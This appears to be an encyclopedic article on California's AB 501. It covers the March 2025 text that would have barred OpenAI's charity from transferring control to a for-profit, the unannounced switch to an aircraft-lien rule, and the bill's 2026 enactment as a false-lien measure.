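# California's AB 501 and the short-lived 2025 amendment aimed at OpenAI's conversion

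## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the plan to change it, up to early 2025

Assembly Bill 501 (AB 501) is a California bill by Diane Papan, a Democratic Assembly member from San Mateo. From 24 March to 3 April 2025, its text would have barred a class of large charities from becoming for-profit companies or moving their major assets to such companies. The text did not name OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, but OpenAI fitted its definition of that class and was then trying to remove its business from the control of the charity that had started it. Papan soon replaced the text with a minor rule about liens on aircraft (a lien is a creditor's claim on property), and in September 2026 the bill became law as a measure against false liens.

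### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, incorporated it in Delaware as OpenAI, Inc. and registered it to do business in California the following month. The founding certificate is quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a coalition of California nonprofits and labor groups sent to the state. Under the certificate, the corporation's property was "irrevocably dedicated" to charitable purposes, and none of its income or assets could benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. The stated purpose was to fund artificial intelligence research and distribute the results for the public good. In 2020 OpenAI, Inc. changed that purpose to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.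 OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

According to OpenAI (2024), the charity raised $137 million in cash, plus computing credits, while its leaders came to think that building AGI would take about $10 billion. So in March 2019 they set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, and moved most of the staff into it. OpenAI (2019) called the new company "capped-profit" because investors and employees could earn a return only up to a limit, and everything above that limit belonged to the charity. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment.

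The charity's board stayed in charge because the charity wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, a managing entity with the power to govern the for-profit. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the company, and only members without a stake could vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, quoted OpenAI's description of this arrangement in a letter to California's attorney general.

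Microsoft later invested about $13 billion. The full terms are not public. Working from secondary accounts, the San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners put Microsoft's share at 75 percent of profits until it recovers its investment, then 49 percent up to a cap of apparently $92 billion. They put the charity's share at 2 percent in the meantime. OpenAI licensed only its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft.

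The board used its control in November 2023, when it fired Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Most employees threatened to quit, Microsoft also applied pressure, and within days Altman was back and the board members who had opposed him were leaving. After that, investors reportedly began to demand an end to the nonprofit arrangement, according to Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*, an April 2025 newsletter article.

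### The plan of December 2024

Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to remove its core business from the charity's control. On 27 December, the company confirmed a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, whose directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and others. In California law, the same term refers to a type of nonprofit.

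The new company would issue ordinary shares and give the charity some of them in exchange for its existing interest, which independent financial advisers would value. Fortune (2024) noted that the limits on investors' returns would probably end, along with the exception for AGI. The charity would hire its own leadership and staff to work on health care, education and science.

OpenAI's plan appeared to end the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI wrote that the new corporation "will run and control OpenAI's operations and business," and it is hard to see what control that leaves for anyone else. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) likewise describes the original proposal as one that would have removed the charity from overseeing the for-profit work. CalMatters (2025), a California news organization, wrote that OpenAI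 had stopped short of saying it would move control to the for-profit, which may be strictly correct.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI wanted to change its structure mainly to raise more money. Large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI could not keep up using donations or its own earnings. It lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. The board wrote that investors were willing to fund OpenAI, but at this scale they wanted conventional equity and a less unusual structure. It also complained that the existing structure did not let it directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission.

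Investors also set deadlines for the conversion. Obsolete reported that those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back with interest if it did not convert by October 2026. A $40 billion round in March 2025, led by the Japanese firm SoftBank, reportedly put $20 billion at risk if the conversion was not complete by the end of that year.

OpenAI's best argument was probably that a charity whose mission is to steer AGI does little for that mission by controlling a laboratory that has run out of money and stopped competing. The trade also had some financial merit for the charity, whose claim on profits above the cap was remote. The petitioners themselves said the cap might be "entirely theoretical," since almost no investment returns 100 times its cost, and they cited projections of no profit before 2029. If the charity instead held shares in a company worth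 hundreds of billions of dollars, it could sell them and spend the proceeds. OpenAI expected the result to be one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history.

### The critics' case

Some critics thought no amount of money could make up for the loss of control. A former OpenAI employee, whom Obsolete did not name, asked readers to imagine a nonprofit in 1943 with the mission of making nuclear technology benefit humanity and a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project, and asked at what price it should sell that interest. By this reasoning, OpenAI's charity exists to bring about safe and widely shared AGI, so money helps only if it can buy a better means to that outcome than the charity already has. The charity governs a leading AI developer, and nothing better is for sale.

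Michael Dorff, a corporate law scholar at UCLA, agreed that he could not see any sum that would let the charity pursue its mission better. Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's center on philanthropy and nonprofits, called the charity's position "priceless." She added that grants for health and education, however generous, would serve a different purpose from the one in the charter, and that a charity must justify a change of purpose in court. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned that a rich nonprofit on the side could let the corporation become a "normal company," with no one holding its product and safety decisions to the original mission.

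The events of November 2023, when the board tried to use its control and lost, complicate this argument. The petitioners took the episode as proof that the charity could no longer protect its assets and that the state had to step in, but it could just as well show that the control was worth less than it appeared. Still, because state attorneys general supervise charities, the charity's formal control of OpenAI gave them some power over the business too, whether or not the board was willing to act. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the restructuring would take away their power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose.

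The other complaint was about private gain. OpenAI had built its early research and its team with tax-exempt donations, and had recruited people by telling them they would work for humanity and not for shareholders. In 2019 it moved the staff and the research into a company with investors. The San Francisco Foundation and its co-petitioners argued that only the charity board's continued control of what it had transferred kept the move from being plainly unlawful. Without that control, they argued, the charity would have given its property to private owners.

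In September 2024, Public Citizen estimated how much the charity should be paid for giving up control of OpenAI. Buyers usually pay a premium of 20 to 30 percent of a company's value for control. OpenAI was then raising money at a reported valuation of $150 billion, 20 percent of which is $30 billion. Public Citizen thought the charity should get well above this, because buyers could redirect the business toward profit and because the charity should also be paid for giving up its claim to returns above the cap. At the $300 billion valuation of March 2025, the same 20 percent comes to $60 billion. In February 2025, Musk, who runs a competitor and was also suing to stop the conversion, offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. Obsolete thought he was probably trying to derail the deal or raise its price, but the petitioners treated his bid as a minimum value for the assets.

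California had made a converting charity pay before. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, the state made it put more than $3 billion into health foundations. Meta, another competitor, warned the attorney general that OpenAI's conversion would set a precedent for startups to enjoy the tax advantages of a charity until they began to make money.

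A fair price would settle the complaint about private gain but not the concern about control. Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, told the public broadcaster KQED (*Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*) that his group did not oppose conversions as such but wanted a proper accounting of the assets and an independent charity at the end of the process.

### What an attorney general can already do

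The attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority over OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit corporations, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She opened a review on 9 October 2024.

California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, meaning property that a charity holds for its stated purpose and may not divert to private benefit. The office can compel witnesses to testify and charities to produce records, sue and recover its costs, and suspend or revoke a charity's registration. California also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in the state, so its oversight covers OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law still governs internal matters such as bylaws and board meetings.

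The attorney general has much less power over a sale or transfer before it happens. California Corporations Code section 5913 requires a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside the normal course of its activities, but it does not require the attorney general's consent. Consent is required in some other cases. For example, under section 5813.5, a California charity with assets needs written approval in advance to become a business corporation. That rule does not obviously apply to OpenAI, Inc., which is a Delaware corporation and planned to remain a charity.

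Hospitals face stricter rules, which lawmakers added in 1996 and which had no equivalent for AI developers. California's *Corporations Code* requires a nonprofit that runs a health facility, including one from out of state, to get the attorney general's written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets, or control over them, to a for-profit. The attorney general has 90 days after receiving notice, with one possible 45-day extension, to consent, refuse or attach conditions, and must hold at least one public meeting before deciding. The attorney general must consider factors including fair market value and any benefit to private persons.

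Section 5913 does not require the attorney general's approval, but an attorney general who objects can sue, and few investors would want to close a deal with that lawsuit pending. Fortune's April 2025 report that OpenAI's plan needed approval from both attorneys general therefore overstated the law but described the practical position fairly well. Chan Loui pointed out that California sets no deadline for the California attorney general's decision on a notice like OpenAI's.

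Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024, before the company published its plan. CalMatters reported that he cited the clauses in OpenAI's articles of incorporation that irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose, and the duty of Bonta's office to protect assets held in charitable trust. He asked for the restructuring plan, an explanation of how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the charity, and the value of those assets, all by 8 January 2025. Bonta's office would not say whether OpenAI had answered, because the investigation was still open.

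People wanted a new law mostly because an attorney general with all these powers can choose not to use them, or can trade them for concessions. Public Citizen seems to have expected a trade. Its letter listed terms for "an agreement permitting the conversion," including a panel of experts to judge when OpenAI had reached AGI and, at a minimum, free licenses to that technology for California and the federal government. Bonta did eventually negotiate, and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records a promise not to object to a revised plan that kept the charity in control. Critics who mainly wanted a fair price could accept this kind of bargaining. Those who thought the charity should not give up control at any price had reason to prefer a statute, because it could forbid the transaction outright and leave the attorney general nothing to approve. But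 a flat ban would also rule out a deal that was good for the charity.

### How a California bill can change its subject

Members of the California legislature must introduce their bills by a deadline that usually falls in February, and a committee normally cannot hear a bill until 30 days after it is introduced. A member who has a topic but no finished text can meet the deadline with a *placeholder bill* (in Sacramento, a "spot bill"), which makes a trivial change to existing law, and add the real text later. The Assembly's Rules Committee assigns each bill to the policy committee that covers its subject, a step called *referral*. If a bill's subject changes, it may have to move to another committee.

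Before the hearing, the author can still rewrite the bill through *author's amendments*. The author gives the new text to the committee's chair, the chair reports it to the full Assembly, and the amended bill goes back to the committee. The committee does not debate or vote on the merits of the amendments. The official history shows the date and the new wording, but the author does not have to give a reason.

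In Sacramento, a *gut and amend* replaces a bill's contents with text on another subject, while the bill keeps its number and author. The practice has a bad reputation because it can get a measure past people who were watching for something else, and it can also remove a controversial proposal without a vote. Papan introduced AB 501 in February 2025, and an amendment on 24 March added the text aimed at OpenAI.

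## The March 2025 text: whom it covered and what it would have forbidden

Papan introduced the first version of AB 501 on 10 February 2025. It dealt with nonprofit mutual benefit corporations, the California form for trade associations and other groups that serve their own members. If the founding papers of such a corporation did not name its first directors, two people would have had to sign them instead of one. According to CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026), which collects the versions of the bill, the neighboring sentence would still have let one person form the corporation. It is hard to believe anyone wanted this as policy, so the text was almost certainly a placeholder.

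On 24 March, Papan used author's amendments to replace AB 501's text with a new chapter of the Corporations Code on "startup venture capital nonprofits." The new text mentioned neither OpenAI nor artificial intelligence, but a day later Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) reported it as a measure to stop OpenAI's conversion.

### The sponsor and the open letter

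The proposal reportedly came from an advocacy group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). POLITICO's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) named CANI as the bill's sponsor, which in Sacramento means an outside group that brings a proposal to a legislator and campaigns for it. The article placed the text aimed at OpenAI in February and its removal in March, both too early. These errors probably do not undermine its account of the sponsor, because CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, commented for the same story and denied a link to Musk but not a role in the bill.

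CANI had recently incorporated, and its funding was later disputed. Warren said the group believed that organizations founded to develop human-level AI for humanity's benefit should stay true to that mission. On its website, CANI called for OpenAI's assets to serve nonprofit purposes.

Supporters of the bill also gathered signatures for an open letter on a website named after the bill. They argued that a nonprofit should have to keep the commitments in its charter, and that OpenAI had committed to building safe AGI for everyone, not for private profit or to concentrate power. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, wrote that he had signed, along with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Meta researcher Yann LeCun and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Warren also counted the Nobel laureate Geoffrey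 Hinton among CANI's supporters, though Marcus did not mention him as a signatory.

The March text followed the supporters' argument only loosely. Whether it covered a charity depended on the charity's finances, its for-profit companies and the turnover on its board, regardless of what its charter promised. It could therefore cover a charity that had promised nothing about AI and exclude a small AI charity that had broken every promise.

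### The six conditions

The March 2025 text defined a startup venture capital nonprofit as any charitable corporation that met at least three of six conditions during any ten-year period. OpenAI, Inc., the charity that controls the OpenAI companies, met four. Most of the figures below come from its Form 990, the yearly return that tax-exempt organizations file with the Internal Revenue Service. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* compiles those returns for 2016 to 2024.

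| Condition (simplified) | OpenAI, Inc. | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue of at least $100 million in any five years | $132.4 million in 2016–2020 | Yes |
| 2. Creates, owns or controls for-profit companies with more than $1 billion in outside investment or commitments | More than $46 billion since October 2024 | Yes |
| 3. Current or former officers, directors or employees have a stake in those companies, or the promise of one | Three of its listed leaders and staff received profits interests in 2023 | Yes |
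| 4. A majority of the board leaves within 12 months | Eight of nine directors left in 2023 | Yes |
| 5. Pay for officers, directors, trustees and key employees exceeds $5 million in a calendar year | Highest figure: $2.1 million, in 2016 | No |
| 6. Total pay exceeds 75 percent of expenses in a calendar year | Highest figure: 59 percent, in 2016 | No |

OpenAI met the revenue condition only because of its early years, when it relied on donations. From 2020 to 2024, the charity took in less than $10 million in total. The billions that customers pay for ChatGPT go to the for-profit companies and do not appear as revenue on the charity's return.

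OpenAI clearly met the requirement for outside investment. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* put the total at more than $46 billion, but Microsoft's earlier $13 billion would have been enough.

Whoever wrote the third and fourth conditions probably had OpenAI in mind. The text counted "profit participating units" as a stake in a company, and OpenAI's staff equity has almost the same name, "profit participation units". OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists three people who took part in a plan that gave them profits interests in a related company.

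The same return shows when directors left the board. The board had nine directors at the start of 2023. Three left between February and May, and five more, including Altman, left in November during the struggle over his dismissal. Altman later returned, but only Adam D'Angelo stayed throughout. High board turnover is weak evidence that a charity is likely to sell its assets, and it is an odd thing to include in a general law unless the author was thinking of November 2023.

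The pay OpenAI reported was far too low to meet either of the two pay conditions. The for-profit companies pay most of the charity's leaders, but even with that money included, the pay listed for 2023 totals less than $1 million. Equity does not make up the difference, because the return values a profits interest at zero on the day a person receives it.

### Charities caught by accident

Meeting three conditions was enough, and the ones on revenue, executive pay and payroll share have nothing to do with investors or for-profit companies. A hypothetical home-care charity has revenue of $300 million a year, pays its fifteen most senior people a total of $5.5 million, and devotes 80 percent of its spending to pay because care is mostly labor. It has no subsidiaries and has never had an investor, yet the March text would have classified it as a startup venture capital nonprofit. If it sold a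 building to a developer for $60 million and another to the same developer three years later for the same price, the second sale would have been illegal. Some real universities and social-service charities would probably have met the same three conditions.

The condition on board departures was also broad. A director whose term expires counts as having "otherwise" departed, so a charity could meet the condition through ordinary elections if most of its directors' terms ended in the same year.

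It is also unclear how a charity could ever have left the class, because the text referred to "any 10-year period" without requiring the period to be recent. Under a literal reading, a charity that once met three conditions would have remained under the bans permanently, however much it had changed.

The condition on outside investment was also flawed. A charity could also meet it if some other for-profit had a stake in one of its companies, but only if that company was one "described in" the clause about $1 billion in outside investment. Any charity that met this alternative would therefore already have met the main test. The drafters may have meant to include every company a charity controls, but then a museum that shared ownership of its gift shop with a retailer would have met the condition.

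Committee hearings are supposed to find faults like these, and most of them were easy to fix. Papan could have made the condition on outside investment mandatory, with a clear threshold of $1 billion. The bill would then not have covered the home-care charity or the museum, but it would still have covered OpenAI.

### The ban on transfers

The March text would have barred a covered charity from transferring assets worth more than $100 million to a person or a for-profit organization as part of a "single transaction." That term covered everything the charity transferred to the same recipient within 60 months of the first transfer, including assets that passed through intermediaries.

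The text defined "asset" and "transfer" even more broadly. Assets included patents, trade secrets and computing systems, the right to use or control any of these, and the "know-how, relationships, and experiences" that come from research. A transfer could be a sale, a license, a lease, an exchange or any other way of giving up full or partial ownership, use or control. OpenAI's charity was already making some transfers of this kind on a small scale. Its 2023 return records $2.4 million in leases to OpenAI Global, one of its for-profit companies.

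The drafters presumably wanted to stop a charity from moving its researchers and their knowledge into a company and then denying that it had transferred anything, which is roughly what critics thought had happened in 2019. But the $100 million limit depended on market price, which is hard to estimate for relationships and experiences. The text also did not exclude cash. If money was an asset, a charity that paid a construction firm $110 million for a new building would arguably have made a forbidden transfer. A court would probably have tried to avoid that result, but little in the text would have supported a different reading.

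### Which ban applied to OpenAI's plan

Bloomberg Law and Marcus both described the bill as a block on OpenAI's conversion, which was a fair account of its likely effect. But the clause banning conversion would probably not have affected the December 2024 plan, because it applied only when a covered charity changed its own form, and under the plan only OpenAI's for-profit arm would change form.

The ban on transfers was the main obstacle to OpenAI's plan, under which the charity would trade its existing interest for shares in the new company and apparently give up control of the business. The text counted an exchange as a transfer and a right of control as an asset. It also covered transfers to a charity's own subsidiaries and affiliates, so OpenAI's plan would not have escaped the ban merely because the new company came from within the group.

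The transfer's value would have far exceeded the limit. The charity reported total assets of only $22.7 million at the end of 2023, but the text used market price rather than the figures in a charity's accounts. Public Citizen's starting estimate for control alone was $30 billion, 300 times the limit.

No court ever interpreted this text, so all of this is inference from its wording. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the charity was not handing anything over, because a subsidiary would change its legal form, the charity's interest would become shares, and new investors would then dilute those shares. That argument might have worked against a narrower law, but the March text also covered a charity that "otherwise" relinquished partial control, which seems to include one that goes from governing a company to holding a minority of its shares.

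The text would probably not have undone the 2019 transfers. Nothing in it applied to earlier deals, and courts generally assume that a new law applies only to future events unless the legislature says otherwise.

### The ban on conversion

The other ban would have stopped any covered charity from becoming a business corporation, a social purpose corporation, a mutual benefit corporation or a public benefit corporation, or from taking any other form that was wholly or partly for-profit. It would have overridden section 5813.5, which lets the attorney general approve some conversions in advance, so covered charities could no longer have received that approval.

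The words "any other wholly or partially for-profit entity" imply that every form on the list is for-profit, but two of them are nonprofits under California law. One is the mutual benefit corporation. Keeping charitable property out of it makes some sense, because it exists for its members and not for the public. The other is the public benefit corporation, the standard form for a California charity. If the term had its California meaning, the text would have forbidden a charity to become a charity. The drafters most likely meant the Delaware kind, the for-profit form that OpenAI had chosen for its business. But they were amending California's Corporations Code without defining the term, and a court would probably have started from the meaning it has there.

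OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, which also raised some doubt about the extent of California's authority. The March text took its definition of a charitable corporation from California's law on supervising charities, which also covers out-of-state charities, so the definition very likely included OpenAI. California's power to stop a Delaware corporation from changing its form is less certain, because that is arguably an internal matter for Delaware law. The ban on transfers had a stronger legal basis because it concerned charitable assets.

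### Price, enforcement and timing

The text made no exception for a sale at a fair price. Under existing law, much of the argument about OpenAI's plan was over how much the charity should receive. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, said in the news report *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025) that the charity's board had a duty to sell its assets at fair market value. If the board accepted less from OpenAI's for-profit arm than Musk had offered, it might have to explain itself to state regulators. Under the March text, the price mattered only in deciding whether a transfer exceeded $100 million.

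The ban suited critics who opposed a sale at any price, but it went well beyond what the San Francisco Foundation wanted. It would also have blocked Musk's own bid, since it covered sales to individuals and to any for-profit company. That is some evidence against the idea that the text was written to help him buy OpenAI, though a competitor could still gain if OpenAI had trouble raising money.

The text left enforcement to the attorney general, who "shall take all necessary actions to ensure compliance." The attorney general could already sue, but under the text could no longer have chosen to settle instead. However, the text set no fine, did not declare a forbidden transfer void and gave nobody else a right to sue. If the attorney general had concluded that OpenAI's restructuring was not a transfer, opponents could have done little beyond asking a court to order the office to act.

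Even if the legislature had passed the March text unchanged, it might have come too late to stop OpenAI's conversion. A California bill can take effect immediately if it contains an urgency clause and two-thirds of each house votes for it. The March text had no such clause, so if enacted in 2025, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2026, leaving OpenAI about nine months to convert. OpenAI already had a strong reason to finish by then, because SoftBank's investment reportedly depended on it converting by the end of 2025, and a pending ban would have given it another. However, Papan could have added an urgency clause later, and the prospect of a ban might have scared off some investors in the meantime.

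## The removal of the text in April 2025 and the claims about why

On 3 April 2025, ten days after the March text appeared, Papan used author's amendments again, this time to replace all of it with a rule about selling aircraft. The bill's history on CalMatters lists no hearing or vote between the two amendments. The March text still had to go through two committees, Banking and Finance and then Judiciary, and neither had taken it up.

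The new rule concerned people who repair or store aircraft and have not been paid. California law lets them keep the aircraft and, once the bill is ten days overdue, sell it at a public auction. They must first publish a notice in a county newspaper or, if the county has none, post it in three of the most public places in the city or place of the sale. Papan's amendment raised the number of places from three to five. It did not change the owner's main protection, which is 20 days' notice by registered mail.

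### How the change came to light

Papan did not announce the amendment, and supporters were still asking for signatures on their open letter. One appeal, *New Bill AB 501 to Prevent OpenAI's Non-profit Conversion* (2025), had appeared on the web forum LessWrong only on 25 March.

StopAI, an activist group that opposes the development of AGI, pointed out the aircraft text on X on 6 April. Marcus, who had signed the letter a few days earlier, thought the group may have been the first to notice. He wrote that his sources had ruled out a clerical error and that Papan's office had confirmed the change, and he asked journalists to find out what had happened. On 7 April, Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported that Papan had rewritten the bill "without announcement" and that the effort was over.

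The organizers of the open letter added a postscript saying they were shocked. Many signers felt betrayed, according to *Bill To Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Conversion Is Now An Aircraft Lien Bill* (2025), a trade news item.

The switch to aircraft liens probably made the episode look stranger than it was. People who follow the California legislature would have recognized a gut and amend, but many of the signatories were scientists and academics with no particular reason to know the practice. Papan needed some other text to keep the bill, so her choice of aircraft liens is almost no evidence of why she dropped the earlier text.

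### Papan's explanation

Papan's office gave a reason within a week. David Burruto, her district director, wrote to KQED that the office had been developing the legislation and doing its due diligence when "it was determined" that the policy was complex and needed more time and resources for vetting and outside input. KQED published this on 9 April. POLITICO reported on 1 May that Papan had said she needed more time to work on the bill.

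Much in the March text supports this claim. Anyone who read it closely after 24 March could have found its drafting faults in an afternoon, and most of them were easy to fix. Whether the state should ban this kind of transaction at all, even at a fair price, was a harder question, and OpenAI's own critics disagreed about it.

The explanation accounts less well for the deletion itself. California's legislative sessions last two years, and under the state constitution a bill introduced in the first year has until 31 January of the second to pass its first house. Papan could have left the March text in place, asked the committees not to hear it yet, and worked on it for the rest of 2025. Gathering input is also easier when people can read the draft.

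In Papan's defense, waiting would have made the text nearly useless against OpenAI's plan. A bill passed in 2026 without an urgency clause would have taken effect in January 2027, a year after the reported deadline in SoftBank's investment. Once she decided that the text needed months of work, keeping it meant a long fight with a rich company over a ban that would probably come too late. But "more time" is then a gentle description of her decision, since the extra time would very likely have let OpenAI finish its conversion.

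In the passage KQED quoted, Burruto did not name anyone the office had consulted or say who had made the determination. The explanation could therefore be true and still leave out a conversation with OpenAI.

### The alleged call from Altman

The claim that OpenAI's chief executive personally intervened comes from Marcus's post. "Rumor has it that Altman called Papan just before the change," he wrote, and he asked what Altman had told her. He did not give a date for the call or say who had told him about it. He attributed the news that the amendment was real to his sources but described the call only as a rumor, so he was presumably less sure of it.

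The trade news item on the aircraft text was less careful. It first presented the claim as a rumor from Marcus, but its last paragraph included a question about what Altman and Papan had discussed "that led to such an unexplained and drastic change," as if both the call and its effect were established. The item contained no new evidence for either.

There is no known record of the call, and neither KQED nor POLITICO mentioned it when they covered the bill. Papan, Altman and OpenAI do not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied it, but their silence means little, because public figures often ignore rumors and it is not clear that any reporter asked them about this one.

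It is plausible that Altman called Papan, since she had proposed to forbid a transaction on which billions of dollars of OpenAI's funding reportedly depended. Such a call would have been legal and fairly routine. But a rumor with no known source, repeated by a committed opponent of the conversion, is weak evidence that it happened. Even proof of a call would not establish whether it changed Papan's mind or what Altman said. He could have threatened her or explained that her bill would also cover half the universities in the state.

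### Lobbying and timing

KQED also quoted Marcus as saying, "You have to smell lobbyists behind the scene trying to cut it down." Both suspicions come from him, so neither corroborates the other. He was inferring this one from OpenAI's past behavior. Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation in 2023, and the company had since worked against several attempts at it.

KQED reported that OpenAI had increased its spending on lobbying Congress sevenfold and had, for the first time, hired lobbyists in Sacramento to oppose bills regulating AI. The company therefore already had people whose job was to deal with bills like AB 501. It would be a little surprising if none of them contacted Papan's office in those ten days, but this is a guess based on OpenAI's interests and resources, and no published account describes such a contact.

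Industry-wide lobbying totals do little to explain why the text was removed. Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, reported that technology companies spent at least $2.5 million lobbying Sacramento in the first half of 2025. That figure covers many companies and many bills, and the lobbying success Wu singled out was the defeat of rules on data centers' energy use.

State disclosure filings would be better evidence. Companies that employ lobbyists in California must report every quarter which bills they lobbied on. The March text was in print from 24 March to 3 April, so any lobbying on it by OpenAI could appear in the company's report for either quarter. Neither KQED nor POLITICO cited these reports in their coverage, and Marcus did not cite them either.

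The filings identify bills only by number, as the California Target Book, a political reference service, notes. An entry for AB 501 would therefore not show which version a company lobbied on, though it is safe to assume that OpenAI was not concerned with the version about aircraft auctions. The filings also do not list each conversation with a legislator. If OpenAI did list the bill, that would establish that it lobbied, but not that Altman called or that the lobbying worked.

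The remaining evidence against Papan's explanation is the timing. The March text appeared at about the time OpenAI was closing the SoftBank round, part of which reportedly depended on the conversion. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to want the text removed quickly, and it was gone by 3 April.

The same dates also fit a more ordinary explanation. Committee staff, lawyers and affected groups first read a new text in the days after it appears, and a bill's author who has doubts can withdraw it most easily before the first hearing. Others besides OpenAI had grounds to object, including the charities covered by accident and the attorney general's office, which would have lost its freedom to settle. There is no evidence that OpenAI or any of these others complained.

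The removal may also have resulted from both complexity and lobbying. A lobbyist's best argument to Papan would have been that her bill was badly drafted and would affect the wrong charities. If OpenAI told her this and she found it was correct, then Burruto's statement and Marcus's suspicion were both accurate. This seems at least as likely as either explanation alone, although there is no direct evidence for it.

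### From aircraft liens to false liens

The aircraft rule never reached a vote. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, which took over the bill on 7 April, postponed a hearing on 30 April. On 12 May, Papan amended the rule so that sellers would also have to post the notice at the airport where the aircraft was, if they knew which airport it was. The legislature then took no action on the bill for almost eight months.

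| Date of text | Subject |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Signatures needed to form a nonprofit mutual benefit corporation |
| 24 March 2025 | Bans on transfers and conversions by startup venture capital nonprofits |
| 3 April 2025 | Public notice of aircraft lien sales |
| 12 May 2025 | The same, with an added notice at the airport |
| 5 January 2026 | Penalties and notice for false liens |
| 1 June 2026 | The same, with a way to remove a false lien without going to court |

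On 5 January 2026, less than four weeks before the constitutional deadline, Papan replaced the aircraft text with a measure against false liens. A lender in California can record a claim on a borrower's property by paying a small fee and filing a short form, called a financing statement, with the Secretary of State. Until this bill, nobody had to tell the person named as the debtor. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, members of the "sovereign citizen" movement, who reject the government's authority, use the form to punish judges and elected officials. A victim may learn of the supposed debt only when a bank refuses a loan. Papan wrote that officials in her own district had complained to her about the practice.

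The January version, summarized in the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), required the Secretary of State to notify the named debtor within 21 days. It also postponed the debtor's court fees to the end of the case and made the filer of a false lien liable for three times those fees. The maximum civil penalty rose from $5,000 to $15,000. In June, Papan added an out-of-court procedure. The named debtor can swear that the filing is false, and the filing office ends it after 30 days unless a court intervenes. The procedure does not apply to filings by banks or public bodies.

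The false-lien bill had no organized support or opposition. The Assembly passed it 75–0 on 29 January 2026, two days before the deadline. According to LegiScan's *CA AB501* (2026), the Senate passed it 39–0 on 20 August, the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 78–0 four days later, and no member voted against it in any committee. The governor signed it on 27 September as Chapter 505 of the 2026 statutes. It has no urgency clause, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Senate's fiscal staff expected it to cost the Secretary of State up to $3 million in each of the first two years, mainly because the office will have to notify about 1.2 million debtors a year.

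None of the provisions on startup venture capital nonprofits remained in the law. Legislators never voted on the March text, so their votes on the false-lien text don't show how they would have voted on it.

### Whether the aircraft text was a placeholder

The text that replaced the amendment in April was probably a placeholder. Like the February version, it did little more than change a number in an existing statute, and the change mattered only in a county without a newspaper. Papan let it sit for months, then replaced it with text on a subject she evidently cared about.

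The May amendment counts slightly against this. A notice at the airport is sensible and probably more useful than two extra notices around town, and Papan would have had no need to improve text she planned to throw away. Perhaps someone on the committee's staff suggested it, or Papan wanted a presentable bill in case she had to move it. She probably wasn't planning the false-lien measure yet, because the Judiciary Committee's analysis relied on a *Los Angeles Times* investigation from July 2025 and a report by secretaries of state from that November. The word "lien" in both versions may therefore be a coincidence.

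If the aircraft text was a placeholder, Papan wanted to keep AB 501 alive. That is consistent with her account, because an author who needs more time on a proposal would want a bill to put it back into. It is equally consistent with her having given in to pressure from OpenAI, because members can introduce only a limited number of bills, and a legislator who drops a proposal under pressure can still use the bill for something else.

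Papan never restored the OpenAI text, which is slightly better evidence that she had given up on it in April. She reopened the bill in May and again in January, and both times she chose something else. But OpenAI had announced earlier in May that the charity would keep control of the business, and by January the attorneys general of California and Delaware had accepted a revised restructuring. Even if Papan had sincerely meant to return to the March text, OpenAI was no longer proposing the transaction it was written to stop.

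## After the bill: accusations against its sponsor and approval of OpenAI's restructuring, 2025–2026

Even after Papan had dropped the March text, OpenAI took an interest in the group behind it. On 1 May 2025, POLITICO reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company and a former chief of staff to Governor Gavin Newsom, had written to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), the bill's reported sponsor. She requested a meeting with CANI's president and asked the group to disclose its funding and whether it had any affiliation or coordination with Elon Musk.

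### OpenAI's suspicions about CANI

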